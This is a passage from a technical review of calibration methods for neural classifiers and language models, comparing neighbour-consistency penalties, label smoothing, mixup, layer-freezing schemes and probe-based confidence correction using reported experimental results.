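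NeSCal performs worst on ECE. Its ECE was lower than that of cross-entropy in seven settings and higher in four, and was the lowest of all methods only on Tiny-ImageNet. Part of the reason is that Horowitz and Gal tuned for NLL. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, tuning for ECE would have lowered ECE from 3.95 to 2.47 per cent but raised NLL from 0.80 to 0.87, losing nearly all of the NLL improvement over cross-entropy. Another reason, according to the theory, is that NeSCal cannot remove overconfidence that neighbours share. Temperature scaling can, and applying it after training removes much of the other methods' lead in ECE.

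Before recalibration, NeSCal had the lowest NLL of all methods only on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet and Jannis. Focal loss had a lower NLL than NeSCal in the other three CIFAR settings. MMCE had the best ECE on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50 and the best NLL on the two-class Amazon task, but on CIFAR-100 its ECE was about the same as with cross-entropy. NeSCal was furthest behind on 20 Newsgroups, where margin-based label smoothing reduced NLL by 22 per cent and reached an accuracy of 82.7 per cent.

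Some of the improvement in NLL comes from refinement. Horowitz and Gal estimated the refinement error of the confidence in the predicted class and found it was lower than with cross-entropy in ten of the eleven settings. Lower refinement error makes it easier for users to identify mistakes. One measure of this, the error rate among the most confident predictions averaged over different shares of predictions kept, fell with ResNet-50 by about 15.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 13.5 per cent on CIFAR-100.

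The results for local calibration are less clear, even though NeSCal acts on neighbours. Local calibration error (LCE), in hundredths, fell from 0.70 to 0.61 on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50 and from 0.13 to 0.09 on CIFAR-100 with WRN, but rose from 0.18 to 0.20 on Tiny-ImageNet. Horowitz and Gal measured distances in each classifier's own features, reduced to 50 dimensions, so scores from different classifiers are not strictly comparable.

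### Where the gains come from

Any penalty on disagreement makes predictions less extreme, which could by itself help an overconfident network. To test this, Horowitz and Gal replaced the nearest-neighbour links with random ones. The table gives the NLL, with ResNet-50 as the image network. For the last column, they adjusted λ so that the random links started with the same total penalty as the nearest-neighbour links.

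| Data | CE | Nearest neighbours | Random links, same λ | Random links, same penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.207 | 0.184 | 0.216 | 0.206 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.803 | 1.039 | 0.879 |
| Helena | 2.565 | 2.553 | 2.589 | 2.564 |

Random links provided almost no benefit, so it matters which examples the graph connects. But the control does not show how close the connected examples must be. On CIFAR-10, about 10 per cent of random links join images of the same class, whereas 78 per cent of the nearest-neighbour links joined images with the same predicted class. Linking random images within each class would test whether anything finer than class membership matters. Finer similarity may not matter, because NLL on CIFAR-10 stayed between 0.178 and 0.184 whether each image had two neighbours or fifty.

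Decaying the penalty was important. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50, a constant λ gave an NLL of 0.873, barely better than cross-entropy's 0.878, while a decaying λ gave 0.803. Decay also did better on the other three CIFAR settings, although Horowitz and Gal tried a wider range of initial strengths for it.

Surprisingly, the better classifiers did not end up giving neighbours more similar predictions. The average divergence between linked predictions on CIFAR-10 was 0.134 after ordinary training, 0.102 with a constant penalty and 0.129 with a decaying one. On CIFAR-100, the divergence was slightly higher with a decaying penalty than with none. Smooth final predictions therefore cannot explain the gains. The penalty probably helps by changing what the network learns midway through training, and the decay then lets the network restore real differences between neighbours.

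If that is right, a network that cannot change its features should benefit less. The two Amazon tasks fit this prediction, since their text encoder was frozen and NLL improved by only 0.4 and 0.6 per cent. But neighbours in these tasks already agreed closely when the penalty began, with average divergences of 0.013 and 0.004, so there was little disagreement to remove. Disagreement alone does not predict the gains either, since it was about the same on 20 Newsgroups as on CIFAR-10, where the improvement was more than eight times as large. Horowitz and Gal suggest that deep image networks have more scope to adapt their features than the shallower networks used for tables and text. But the data and training schedules also differed between these networks. They did not run the more direct test of training the same image network with and without a frozen backbone.

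### Corrupted images and training cost

NeSCal mostly kept its advantage over cross-entropy on images degraded by noise, blur and other corruptions. It was more accurate in all five image settings and had better NLL and ECE in four. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images with WRN, it raised accuracy from 47.5 to 49.3 per cent and lowered ECE from 25.5 to 19.0 per cent. The model was still severely overconfident, and focal loss achieved a lower ECE of 16.1 per cent.

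NeSCal added less than 1 per cent to the training time of the image networks. The relative increase was larger for small networks, up to 97 per cent on the two-class Amazon task, but that was 1.4 seconds. Building the graph took up to 27 seconds on CIFAR and 146 seconds on the 90,000 training images of Tiny-ImageNet. This time grows with the square of the number of examples, so the 1.28 million images of ImageNet would take about eight hours, though an approximate search for neighbours would be faster.

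Tuning takes additional compute. For CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, Horowitz and Gal tried six warm-up lengths with five penalty strengths each. They also tested three rules for choosing the warm-up length based on the network's state, but none worked consistently across datasets.

### Neighbours and wrong labels

Smoothing over neighbours might also protect a network from wrong training labels, because most neighbours of a mislabelled image have correct labels. Horowitz and Gal tested this by randomising 20 or 40 per cent of the labels in CIFAR-100. ECE fell for both networks at both noise levels, but NLL and accuracy improved in only one of the four cases. For the ResNet-50 with 40 per cent noise, ECE fell from 16.0 to 9.7 per cent, but the classifier got worse on the other two measures, with accuracy falling from 61.0 to 57.0 per cent and NLL rising from 1.71 to 1.92. They used the penalty settings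 chosen for clean labels, so retuning might have reduced the damage.

An older method with a similar penalty was designed for this problem. Iscen, Valmadre and colleagues (2022), in *Learning with Neighbor Consistency for Noisy Labels*, compare each prediction with the average prediction of its neighbours:

loss = (1 − α) · NLL + α · (average of KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄ᵢ) over the batch)

Here p̄ᵢ is the average prediction for example i's nearest neighbours in the batch, giving more weight to those with more similar features. Both pᵢ and p̄ᵢ are computed from logits divided by a temperature of 2. When some labels were wrong, the best value of the weight α was 0.9, which made the penalty count much more than the labels.

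Gradients also pass through the feature similarities that set the neighbours' weights, so the network can lower the penalty by changing its predictions or by moving an example away from neighbours with different predictions. Iscen and colleagues found that training with the penalty separated the classes more clearly in feature space, which they attribute to the gradients through the similarities. NeSCal's graph is fixed, so it has no such gradients.

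The aim was to improve accuracy rather than calibration. Accuracy rose from 71.7 to 74.4 per cent on Clothing1M, a large set of clothing photographs with naturally noisy labels, and from 75.8 to 77.1 per cent on mini-WebVision, a collection of images from the web. After ordinary training on artificially mislabelled images, the network gave the wrong training labels probabilities near one. With the penalty and up to 40 per cent noise, it gave most of those labels probabilities near zero. At 80 per cent noise, it gave low probabilities to the correct labels too.

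On the CIFAR datasets, Iscen and colleagues combined their neighbour penalty with an existing method that discourages the classifier from memorising labels. Most of the gain came from the existing method. On CIFAR-100 with 40 per cent noise, ordinary training reached 46.2 per cent accuracy, the existing method alone reached 74.0 per cent, and the two combined reached 74.2 per cent.

Timing may help explain why NeSCal did not show similar gains in accuracy. Iscen and colleagues found that when label noise is high, the penalty must begin at the start of training, before the network memorises wrong labels. NeSCal applies its penalty only after a warm-up and then fades it out. Horowitz and Gal also kept the version of each network with the lowest validation NLL, which limits memorisation even without a penalty. This may partly explain why their ordinary ResNet-50 reached 61.0 per cent accuracy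 with 40 per cent noise, though the two studies also trained their networks differently.

The two penalties also treat disagreement among neighbours differently. Suppose an image has a prediction of 0.5 and two equally similar neighbours have predictions of 1 and 0. The method of Iscen and colleagues gives no penalty because the neighbours' average is also 0.5, whereas NeSCal gives a penalty of 0.31 on each link. Horowitz and Gal need a penalty on every link because their bound on calibration error applies to individual pairs. For noisy labels, an average is more useful because one mislabelled neighbour has less influence on it. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) continues the work on neighbour consistency for noisy labels.

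## How tightly training packs each class, and what that does to calibration

Ordinary training separates the classes in feature space, as the neighbour penalty of Iscen and colleagues does, and continues to separate them long after the network classifies every training image correctly. Tightly packed, well-separated classes make the network's predictions very confident, and that confidence may be unjustified on new images.

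### Neural collapse

In 2020, Vardan Papyan and two co-authors described a pattern they called neural collapse, which appears in networks trained well past the point of zero training error. The features of each class shrink towards a single point, the class mean. The class means spread out until they all lie equally far from their common centre, at equal angles to one another. With three classes, the means form an equilateral triangle, and with four, a regular tetrahedron. This arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF. The final layer's weight vector for each class also comes to point in the direction of that class's mean.

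Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, measure the packing with

NC1 = (1/K) trace(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)

where K is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance of the features around their class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean, and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse. NC1 falls when classes tighten or move apart. Halving the length of every feature vector leaves it unchanged, so it measures packing separately from length.

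Once the classes have collapsed, longer features are the easiest way left to lower the training loss. Write g for the gap between the true class's logit and the others, which are then all equal. The confidence is

p = 1 / (1 + (K − 1)·exp(−g))

With ten classes, a gap of 5 between the top logit and each of the others gives a confidence of 0.94. If the features double in length and the final layer stays the same, the gap grows to 10 and the confidence to 0.9996. Cross-entropy loss on a correctly classified training image always falls as the gap grows, so only weight decay, a penalty on large weights, limits the features' length.

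Guo and colleagues tracked this process in a ResNet-18 that they trained on CIFAR-10 for 800 passes without data augmentation. NC1 kept falling on both training and test images. It fell even for misclassified test images, whose spread they measured around the mean of the wrongly predicted class, so these images were moving closer to the wrong class's centre. The network also became more confident about them. After pass 350, the average loss on misclassified images and the test ECE both rose. They attribute this to excessive packing, but the last cut in the learning rate also came at pass 350, and their single training run isn't enough to tell which was responsible.

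### Training neighbours agree too often

New images never collapse as completely as training images do. Suppose a small region near the boundary between dogs and cats contains 100 training images, 99 of them dogs. The network separated them this well partly by learning quirks of individual training images, which doesn't help with new ones. Of 100 new images that land in the region, perhaps 85 are dogs. A kernel estimate from the training images would put the probability of a dog at 0.99, and a final layer fitted to them would predict something similar, but the right probability is 0.85. KCal therefore takes its neighbours from the calibration set.

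*The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar and Lucas, 2022) divides a network's calibration error on new data into its calibration error on the training set and the gap between the two. Networks are typically well calibrated on their training data, so the gap accounts for most of the error on new data. In the paper's experiments, this gap was no larger than the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test performance. Changes that shrink the generalisation gap, such as more data, heavier augmentation or a smaller model, should therefore improve calibration too.

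Three wide ResNets in *Decoupling Feature Extraction and Classification Layers for Calibrated Neural Networks* (Jordahn and Olmos, 2024) fit this pattern. They matched their training images closely, so their test error is close to the generalisation gap. Test error was 28.4 per cent and ECE was 21.7 per cent on CIFAR-100, compared with 7.5 and 5.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 4.9 and 3.5 per cent on SVHN. ECE was between 70 and 80 per cent of the error rate on each dataset, so the networks were confident about most of their mistakes.

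### Label smoothing shortens features and tightens classes

Label smoothing shares what it takes off the true class's training target among all classes:

target = (1 − δ)·y + δ/K

With ten classes and δ = 0.05, the target is 0.955 for the true class and 0.005 for each of the others. A network matches this target when the true class's logit exceeds each of the others by log(0.955/0.005), or about 5.25. Any larger gap increases the loss, so the features have an optimal length, unlike under plain cross-entropy.

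Guo and colleagues also solved a simplified model of training that treats the features as free variables. In the best solution, weight decay and smoothing affect the logit gap only through their sum:

g = log(K/s − K + 1), where s = δ + λ√(KN)

Here N is the number of training examples and λ is the geometric mean of the weight-decay strengths on the features and on the final layer. With neither smoothing nor weight decay, the gap is infinite. Increasing either reduces the gap in the same way.

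In their experiments, label smoothing made the features and the final layer's weights much shorter, as the theory predicts. But it also packed each class more tightly than cross-entropy did, giving a lower NC1. The table shows how these two changes affected ECE, in per cent, before and after temperature scaling. STL-10 is another set of photographs in ten classes.

| Data | Cross-entropy, before | Cross-entropy, after | Label smoothing, before | Label smoothing, after |
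|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.13 | 1.41 | 3.78 | 1.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.89 | 5.56 | 6.73 | 6.52 |
| STL-10 | 10.51 | 1.30 | 12.51 | 2.12 |

Before temperature scaling, label smoothing improved calibration on both CIFAR sets. On STL-10 it shortened the features so much that the network became underconfident, so the fitted temperature was 0.6, which sharpens the predictions. After temperature scaling, the smoothed networks had a higher ECE than the unsmoothed ones on all three datasets. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the tighter packing. Temperature scaling can correct for the length of the features, but it leaves a misclassified image's features close to the centre of the wrong class.

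### When shorter features act as a temperature

Park, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Impact of Regularization on Calibration and Robustness*, compare the two operations directly. Dividing the features by T changes the logits from Wh + b to

Wh/T + b

while temperature scaling changes them to (Wh + b)/T. The results differ by b·(T − 1)/T, so they are identical if the final layer's offsets b are zero.

The earlier prediction had logits of 2, 1 and 0. With zero offsets, halving the features has the same effect as a temperature of 2. But if 0.8 of the second logit comes from its offset, halving the features gives logits of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the first class barely stays ahead. At a quarter of the features' original length, the logits are 0.5, 0.85 and 0, and the prediction changes to the second class.

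Such changes are rare in practice because trained offsets are close to zero. Park and colleagues took correctly classified images and moved their features towards the origin in 100 equal steps, noting when the predicted class first changed. They tested four kinds of network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and in all cases but one the first change came after step 98 on average. The exception was DeiT-T, a small vision transformer, on ImageNet, where the average was step 90, when the features had a tenth of their length left.

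They then measured feature length and ECE on ImageNet for networks trained with label smoothing, mixup and CutMix. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another. Feature length is the root mean square of a feature vector's entries. Similarity is the cosine between the features and the point in feature space where the loss for the class is lowest.

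| Network | Training | Accuracy (%) | Length | Similarity | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Plain | 76.1 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 7.4 |
| | Label smoothing | 77.1 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 4.2 |
| | Mixup | 76.6 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 20.2 |
| | CutMix | 78.0 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 16.9 |
| Swin-T | Plain | 75.8 | 1.38 | 0.36 | 9.5 |
| | Label smoothing | 76.3 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 3.3 |
| | Mixup | 78.2 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 1.3 |
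| | CutMix | 78.7 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 5.0 |

All three methods cut the length of the features by about half or more. Park and colleagues attribute the better calibration to this shortening, and warn that too much of it can make a model underconfident. But length alone does not determine calibration. In the ResNet-50, label smoothing and mixup produced features of almost the same length, yet the ECE was 4.2 per cent with one and 20.2 per cent with the other. Confidence also depends on the direction of the features and on the final layer's weights, and both change during training. Shortening the features is exactly equivalent to raising the temperature only when the final layer is fixed.

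Label smoothing also shortens different feature vectors by different factors. In the ResNet-50, the standard deviation of the lengths rose from about 15 to 24 per cent of their average. In effect, each image gets its own temperature, and fitting a single temperature afterwards cannot undo that.

Calibration suffers when the shortening goes too far, as publicly available networks show. The deep-learning library PyTorch offers two versions of MobileNetV2, a small image network. The newer version was trained with label smoothing, mixup and CutMix, and its features are about a third as long. Accuracy is nearly the same, at 72.0 against 71.9 per cent, but ECE is 36.7 per cent, up from 2.8. Anyone who downloads the newer version and doesn't recalibrate it gets much less reliable probabilities.

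### Mixup fills the space between classes

Mixup draws a number λ between zero and one and blends two training images and their labels in the proportions λ and 1 − λ. An image that is 70 per cent dog and 30 per cent cat gets the label (0.7, 0.3), so the network has to learn features that produce uncertain predictions.

In *Pushing Boundaries*, Fisher, Meng and Papyan (2024) trained a wide ResNet and a vision transformer with mixup on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), then projected the training features of three classes onto a plane. Blends of two images from the same class gathered at that class's corner of the simplex, whatever the value of λ. Blends of different classes formed narrow channels along the decision boundary, with the most even blends near the middle. In networks trained without mixup, the same blends formed a noisy cloud between the classes.

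Neural collapse still occurs within each class under mixup, but mixup adds a path between the classes along which confidence falls gradually. Fisher and colleagues argue that this improves calibration because errors become more common along the same path. A test image whose features lie near the middle of the path gets low confidence, and a small disturbance could put it on the wrong side of the boundary. The argument assumes that test images behave like slightly disturbed blends, but the plots cover only training data.

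Their theory matches part of the observed pattern. If the final layer's weights form a simplex ETF, the best features for a same-class blend do not depend on λ, while those for a different-class blend combine the two classes' weight vectors. The predicted channels form a hexagon, but the observed ones were more elongated in some plots. Accuracy rose in five of the six combinations of network and dataset, with the largest gain for the vision transformer on CIFAR-100, from 60.0 to 69.8 per cent. It fell only for the wide ResNet on FashionMNIST, from 95.1 to 94.2 per cent.

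### Over-compressed features are harder to recalibrate

Scaling with a single temperature removes uniform overconfidence, so comparing classifiers after scaling is more informative about their features. Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Calibration Bottleneck*, call one model more "calibratable" than another if it has lower calibration error after both receive the same post-hoc correction.

Strengthening weight decay in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 first lowered and then raised the ECE before temperature scaling. The ECE after temperature scaling kept rising as weight decay increased, even though accuracy improved. It also rose over the course of training.

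To find where in the network the damage occurs, Wang and Zhang froze the layers up to a given depth, trained a new linear classifier on their output for ten passes, and fitted a temperature. They repeated this at many depths, for several networks and a range of weight-decay strengths. Accuracy increased with depth. ECE after temperature scaling fell through the lower and middle layers, then rose sharply in the last few. In the ResNet-18, going from layer 15 to layer 17 added only 0.14 percentage points of accuracy but raised the ECE considerably.

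They suspected that the last layers discard too much information. To test this, they trained a small decoder to reconstruct the original image from each layer's features. Reconstruction error jumped in the same layers where ECE rose, and the jump was larger with stronger weight decay. At layers 11 and 13, all the networks had similar reconstruction errors and similar ECEs. Reconstruction error is a rough measure because it also includes the loss of details irrelevant to the class, such as background colour.

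Wang and Zhang found better evidence by stopping the training of the top layers partway through. The earlier they froze these layers, the lower the final ECE after temperature scaling, but accuracy fell too. This led to progressively layer-peeled training (PLP), which divides the network into groups of layers and freezes them one at a time from the top down. With 11 groups and 350 passes, the final layer stops learning after about 32 passes, while the lowest layers learn until the end. PLP changes the features because the lower layers have to adapt to a final layer that has had little training.

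The table gives results on CIFAR-100 after temperature scaling, averaged over five runs, with figures for two networks in each cell. "Stronger weight decay" means five times the standard amount.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.8, 74.6 | 2.61, 2.73 | 0.99, 0.96 |
| Stronger weight decay | 77.3, 78.1 | 4.60, 4.04 | 0.92, 0.87 |
| Label smoothing | 76.2, 75.1 | 4.41, 5.08 | 1.05, 1.15 |
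| Mixup | 76.9, 77.5 | 1.18, 2.77 | 0.92, 0.93 |
| PLP | 75.5, 74.2 | 0.93, 1.09 | 0.86, 0.89 |

PLP's ECE is slightly lower than mixup's for the first network and by far the lowest for the second. Wang and Zhang call its accuracy competitive, which is true compared with standard training. But they ran PLP with the stronger weight decay, and its accuracy is 1.8 and 3.9 percentage points lower than that of ordinary training with the same weight decay.

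On CIFAR-100, stronger weight decay raised ECE but lowered NLL. The more compressed networks gave better probabilities overall because their gain in refinement outweighed their loss in calibration. The same happened on CIFAR-10, whereas on SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet stronger weight decay made both scores worse. A less compressed network might suit someone who needs accurate confidence values and can adjust them only with a temperature, but it might not suit someone who mainly needs to separate likely from unlikely cases.

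### Tighter clusters as an improvement

Other researchers treat tight clusters as a sign of good features. In *Improved Trainable Calibration Method for Neural Networks on Medical Imaging Classification*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) add a penalty called DCA to the training loss. The penalty is the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each batch. Across four medical datasets and four networks, it cut average ECE from 10.1 to 3.5 per cent, compared with 4.3 per cent for temperature scaling, and accuracy stayed about the same. In t-SNE plots of the features, each class was more densely packed with the penalty, which they take as evidence of a better representation. The LoCal paper uses cluster plots to make a similar case for LoCal Nets.

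The measured results don't follow the plots closely. The plots showed the most striking separation on Kather, a set of tissue images, where two tissue types moved away from the rest, but the plotted AlexNet's accuracy went from 90.6 to 90.5 per cent and its ECE only from 2.8 to 2.4 per cent. t-SNE is designed to keep neighbours together but does not preserve distances, so a cluster's density in the plot is weak evidence of its density in feature space. Liang and colleagues also kept the pretrained backbones fixed, so the penalty could change only the few layers above them.

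Much of the disagreement disappears when we distinguish the spread within a class from the mixing between classes. For example, three networks could each place some new images in their dog clusters.

| Network | Position of the images | Share of dogs | Lowest possible NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All at one point | 95% | 0.199 |
| B | 80% well inside the cluster, 20% near its edge | 100% inside, 75% at the edge | 0.112 |
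| C | All at one point | 99% | 0.056 |

Networks A and B are equally accurate. A can be perfectly calibrated by predicting 0.95 for every image, but tight packing has reduced its refinement, so its confidence no longer separates doubtful images from clear ones, as B's does. C packs its images as tightly as A but does better than B because fewer cats end up among its dogs. Tight clusters help if new images of different classes rarely mix in them, but the positions of training images are poor evidence of that.

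The studies differ on this point. Guo and colleagues measured spread on both training and test images, and their most worrying result concerns misclassified test images, which resemble the cats in network A. Fisher and colleagues plotted only training features. Wang and Zhang measured lost image detail rather than spread or mixing, but they tested calibration on new images. When discussing their plots, Liang and colleagues do not say whether the points are training or test images. The CIFAR-100 results with stronger weight decay suggest that both sides can also be right about the same network. Accuracy rose by 3.5 percentage points in both networks, so fewer new images were misclassified, but those that were misclassified were harder to recognise as doubtful.

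### Retraining the layers above a frozen backbone

If training the backbone and final layer together causes overconfidence, training them separately may reduce it. Jordahn and Olmos propose two-stage training (TST). They train the whole network as usual, then freeze the convolutional or attention layers and replace the layers above them with three randomly initialised ones. They train these new layers on the same data with the same loss. This second stage is short, and wide ResNets reached their best validation loss after an average of 1.2 passes through the data.

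The variational form, V-TST, adds noise in the second stage. Instead of a single vector, the new layers compute a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each input, and training draws a random vector u from the corresponding normal distribution. The loss is

loss = −E[log p(y | u)] + (1/d) · KL( N(μ, σ²) ‖ N(0, I) )

where d is the length of u. The second term pulls every distribution towards the same standard normal distribution. This prevents the network from gaining certainty by placing classes ever farther apart or by reducing the noise to nothing. To make a prediction, V-TST averages the probabilities over several draws, ten in the results below.

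| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE | SVHN accuracy | SVHN ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.5 | 5.88 | 71.6 | 21.74 | 95.1 | 3.48 |
| Temperature scaling | 92.5 | 4.40 | 71.6 | 15.24 | 95.1 | 1.88 |
| TST | 92.6 | 2.18 | 71.3 | 7.07 | 95.1 | 0.43 |
| V-TST | 92.6 | 1.27 | 71.9 | 5.83 | 94.8 | 0.47 |

Neither method changes the output of the convolutional layers. The new layers compute a new feature vector just below the final layer, much as KCal's projection does, but they can't separate images that the backbone has mapped to the same point. The improvement in ECE therefore shows that much of the overconfidence came from the upper layers, not the backbone.

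The extra layers alone do not explain the improvement. When Jordahn and Olmos trained the same enlarged networks in one stage on CIFAR-10, ECE was 6.74 per cent for the TST design and 4.72 for V-TST. They suggest that a classifier on frozen features cannot keep pushing training images away from the decision boundary. The short second stage may be just as important, since it gives the new layers little time to become overconfident. This would fit Wang and Zhang's finding that training the final layer lightly improves calibration.

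TST helps less when the backbone was pretrained on other data. With a pretrained vision transformer fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet, TST raised ECE from 2.19 to 3.47 per cent, while V-TST lowered it to 1.96 per cent. Both methods kept a large advantage on corrupted images, but on CIFAR-10 and SVHN they were worse than the original network at recognising images from an unfamiliar dataset.

V-TST also suggests that compression does not always harm calibration. Its loss has the same form as the variational information bottleneck, a method that limits how much information the features retain about the input. *Flexible Variational Information Bottleneck* (2024) found that several bottleneck methods improve ECE, and its own version had the best average over five datasets. However, the comparison allowed any compression strength that kept validation accuracy above 50 per cent, so the low ECE may have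 come with lower accuracy. The noise that bottleneck methods add to the features makes neighbouring classes overlap, so inputs near a boundary get uncertain predictions. Neural collapse also removes information, but it leaves the classes far apart and the predictions certain.

### Random masks on the final layers

Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking*, also retrain only the layers above a frozen backbone. They use "classifier shift" to mean a consistent difference between confidence and accuracy that arises in the classifier itself. They noticed that randomly switching off some of a trained final layer's weights made its predictions less extreme, but switching off many reduced accuracy. Retraining the layer for a few passes with this masking in place improved calibration and preserved accuracy.

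The full method, MaC-Cal, replaces the final layer with a small two-layer classifier. At the start of each pass it keeps every weight with probability q and sets the rest to zero. The zeroed weights do not learn during that pass. The value of q starts at 0.5 and changes after each pass according to

q ← q + clip(confidence − γ·accuracy)

where both averages come from the training set, γ is slightly below one to allow for overfitting, and the clip limits the size of each step. As printed, the formula keeps more weights when confidence is too high, although masking more weights is what lowered confidence in the earlier test. The sign may be a misprint. Ni and colleagues report better calibration than competing methods, including on corrupted images. As the backbone stays fixed, any gain comes from refitting the classifier to the features it already had.

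### A learned and a fixed classifier on one backbone

In BalCAL, the same group lets the backbone change. Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration*, attach two classifiers to one backbone. One is an ordinary final layer. The other has fixed weights in the shape of a simplex ETF, with a small trainable adapter in front of it. The final prediction is a weighted average of the two:

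p = γ · p_learned + (1 − γ) · p_fixed

The same weight γ, which is unrelated to MaC-Cal's γ, balances the two training losses, both of which train the backbone. The length β of the fixed weights acts like an inverse temperature. With β = 1, the fixed classifier is extremely underconfident. On its own, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 92 per cent, but its ECE was 67 per cent, which implies an average confidence of around 25 per cent.

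After each pass, BalCAL chooses γ so that average confidence on the training set equals δ times the training accuracy, with δ between 0.91 and 0.99. If training accuracy is 100 per cent, δ is 0.95, and the two classifiers have average confidences of 0.999 and 0.25 in the same class, then γ has to be about 0.93. For underconfident networks, for instance after strong mixup, Ni and colleagues lengthen the fixed weights so that averaging raises confidence instead.

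They used the same type of wide ResNet as Jordahn and Olmos. ECE after temperature scaling is in brackets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE | SVHN accuracy | SVHN ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.3 | 6.38 (1.12) | 70.8 | 21.63 (3.10) | 95.1 | 3.32 (0.72) |
| Fixed classifier, adjusted β | 91.9 | 0.87 (0.87) | 71.5 | 5.78 (5.78) | 95.8 | 0.80 (0.92) |
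| BalCAL | 92.2 | 0.76 (0.69) | 73.2 | 4.21 (3.97) | 95.5 | 0.24 (0.59) |

BalCAL improved accuracy on all three datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 60.5 to 65.2 per cent and lowered ECE from 4.4 to 1.4 per cent. It also recognised unfamiliar images better than ordinary training did. Its classes looked tighter and better separated in t-SNE plots, so in this case tight-looking clusters accompanied good calibration.

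Most of the reduction in ECE, though, seems to come from controlling confidence. A fixed classifier alone, with β adjusted after each pass, achieved much of it. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling gave the ordinary network an ECE of 3.10 per cent, lower than BalCAL's 4.21 per cent, or 3.97 per cent when BalCAL was temperature-scaled too.

The comparison also suggests that a poorly fitted temperature made two-stage training look more necessary than it was. In Jordahn and Olmos's experiments, temperature scaling lowered the ECE on CIFAR-100 only to 15.24 per cent, while Ni and colleagues got 3.10 per cent from a network of the same design that started with nearly the same ECE. Both two-stage methods, TST and V-TST, have an ECE above 3.10 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the better-fitted temperature also beats TST and slightly beats V-TST, and the two-stage methods stay ahead only on SVHN. The networks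 were trained separately, so small differences mean little, and the conclusion rests mainly on the large gap on CIFAR-100.

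## Calibrating language models through their internal features

The classifiers discussed so far choose from a fixed list of classes. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, often without such a list. Asked for the capital of Australia, it could write "Canberra" or "The capital is Canberra", and it spreads its probability over all such phrasings. The probability of any one phrasing is therefore a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Calibration here means that the confidence in an answer matches the chance that the answer is correct. The label for any answer is either correct or incorrect.

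A language model's confidence can be measured by the probability of the chosen letter in a multiple-choice question, by a confidence score in the model's output, or by the share of repeated answers that agree. It can also be estimated with a probe, a small classifier that predicts correctness from the model's features. These features are usually the few thousand numbers computed at the last token, just before the final layer, though some probes use an earlier layer.

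Many tests of confidence report AUROC as well as ECE. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random confidences score 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Rescaling the confidences without changing their order leaves AUROC unchanged, so AUROC reflects refinement rather than calibration.

### Finding where a model is over- or underconfident

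In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, published in May 2026, Katarzyna Kobalczyk and Mihaela van der Schaar use neighbours to find the kinds of question on which a language model's confidence is too high or too low. They keep the language model frozen, run it on each question, and record its features, its confidence f and the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A separate network with two hidden layers then turns the features into a vector u of 128 numbers.

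The kernel estimate is the usual one, except that it averages the residuals r = y − f instead of the labels:

δ(x) = Σⱼ κ(u, uⱼ) rⱼ / Σⱼ κ(u, uⱼ)

A negative δ means that the model is overconfident on questions like x, and a positive δ means that it is underconfident. The network learns u by minimising

loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ δ(xᵢ)² + λ · (1/n) Σᵢ max(0, 20 − mᵢ)²

where mᵢ is the total kernel weight around example i.

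The first term rewards neighbourhoods in which the errors have the same sign. Suppose a model answers two equally common kinds of question with a confidence of 0.6, and gets 80 per cent of the first kind and 40 per cent of the second right. If every neighbourhood mixes the two kinds equally, δ is zero everywhere. If the network separates them, δ is +0.2 for the first kind and −0.2 for the second, and the average of δ² rises to 0.04.

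The network could raise the first term by isolating every example, since δ would then equal that example's own residual. The second term discourages this by penalising a total weight below 20. Even the average of 20 equally weighted outcomes has a standard error of 0.11 when the true rate is one half, so the loss can still reward patterns that arose by chance. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore choose the bandwidth and λ using the Brier score of the corrected confidences on validation data.

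The final correction moves f towards zero if δ is negative and towards one if δ is positive, by a fraction tanh(α|δ|) of the remaining distance. The value of α is also chosen on validation data. If α = 1 and δ = −0.1, a confidence of 0.8 is corrected to 0.72.

### Twelve models on four benchmarks

The twelve models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters and came from four families: Qwen3 (1.7B, 4B and 8B), Ministral 3 (3B, 8B and 14B), Llama 3.1 and 3.2 (1B, 3B and 8B) and Gemma 3 (1B, 4B and 12B). All were base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice: MMLU, which covers 57 subjects; MMLU-Pro, a harder version; and MedMCQA, which covers medicine. The task in the fourth, HH-RLHF, is to identify which of two responses a human preferred.

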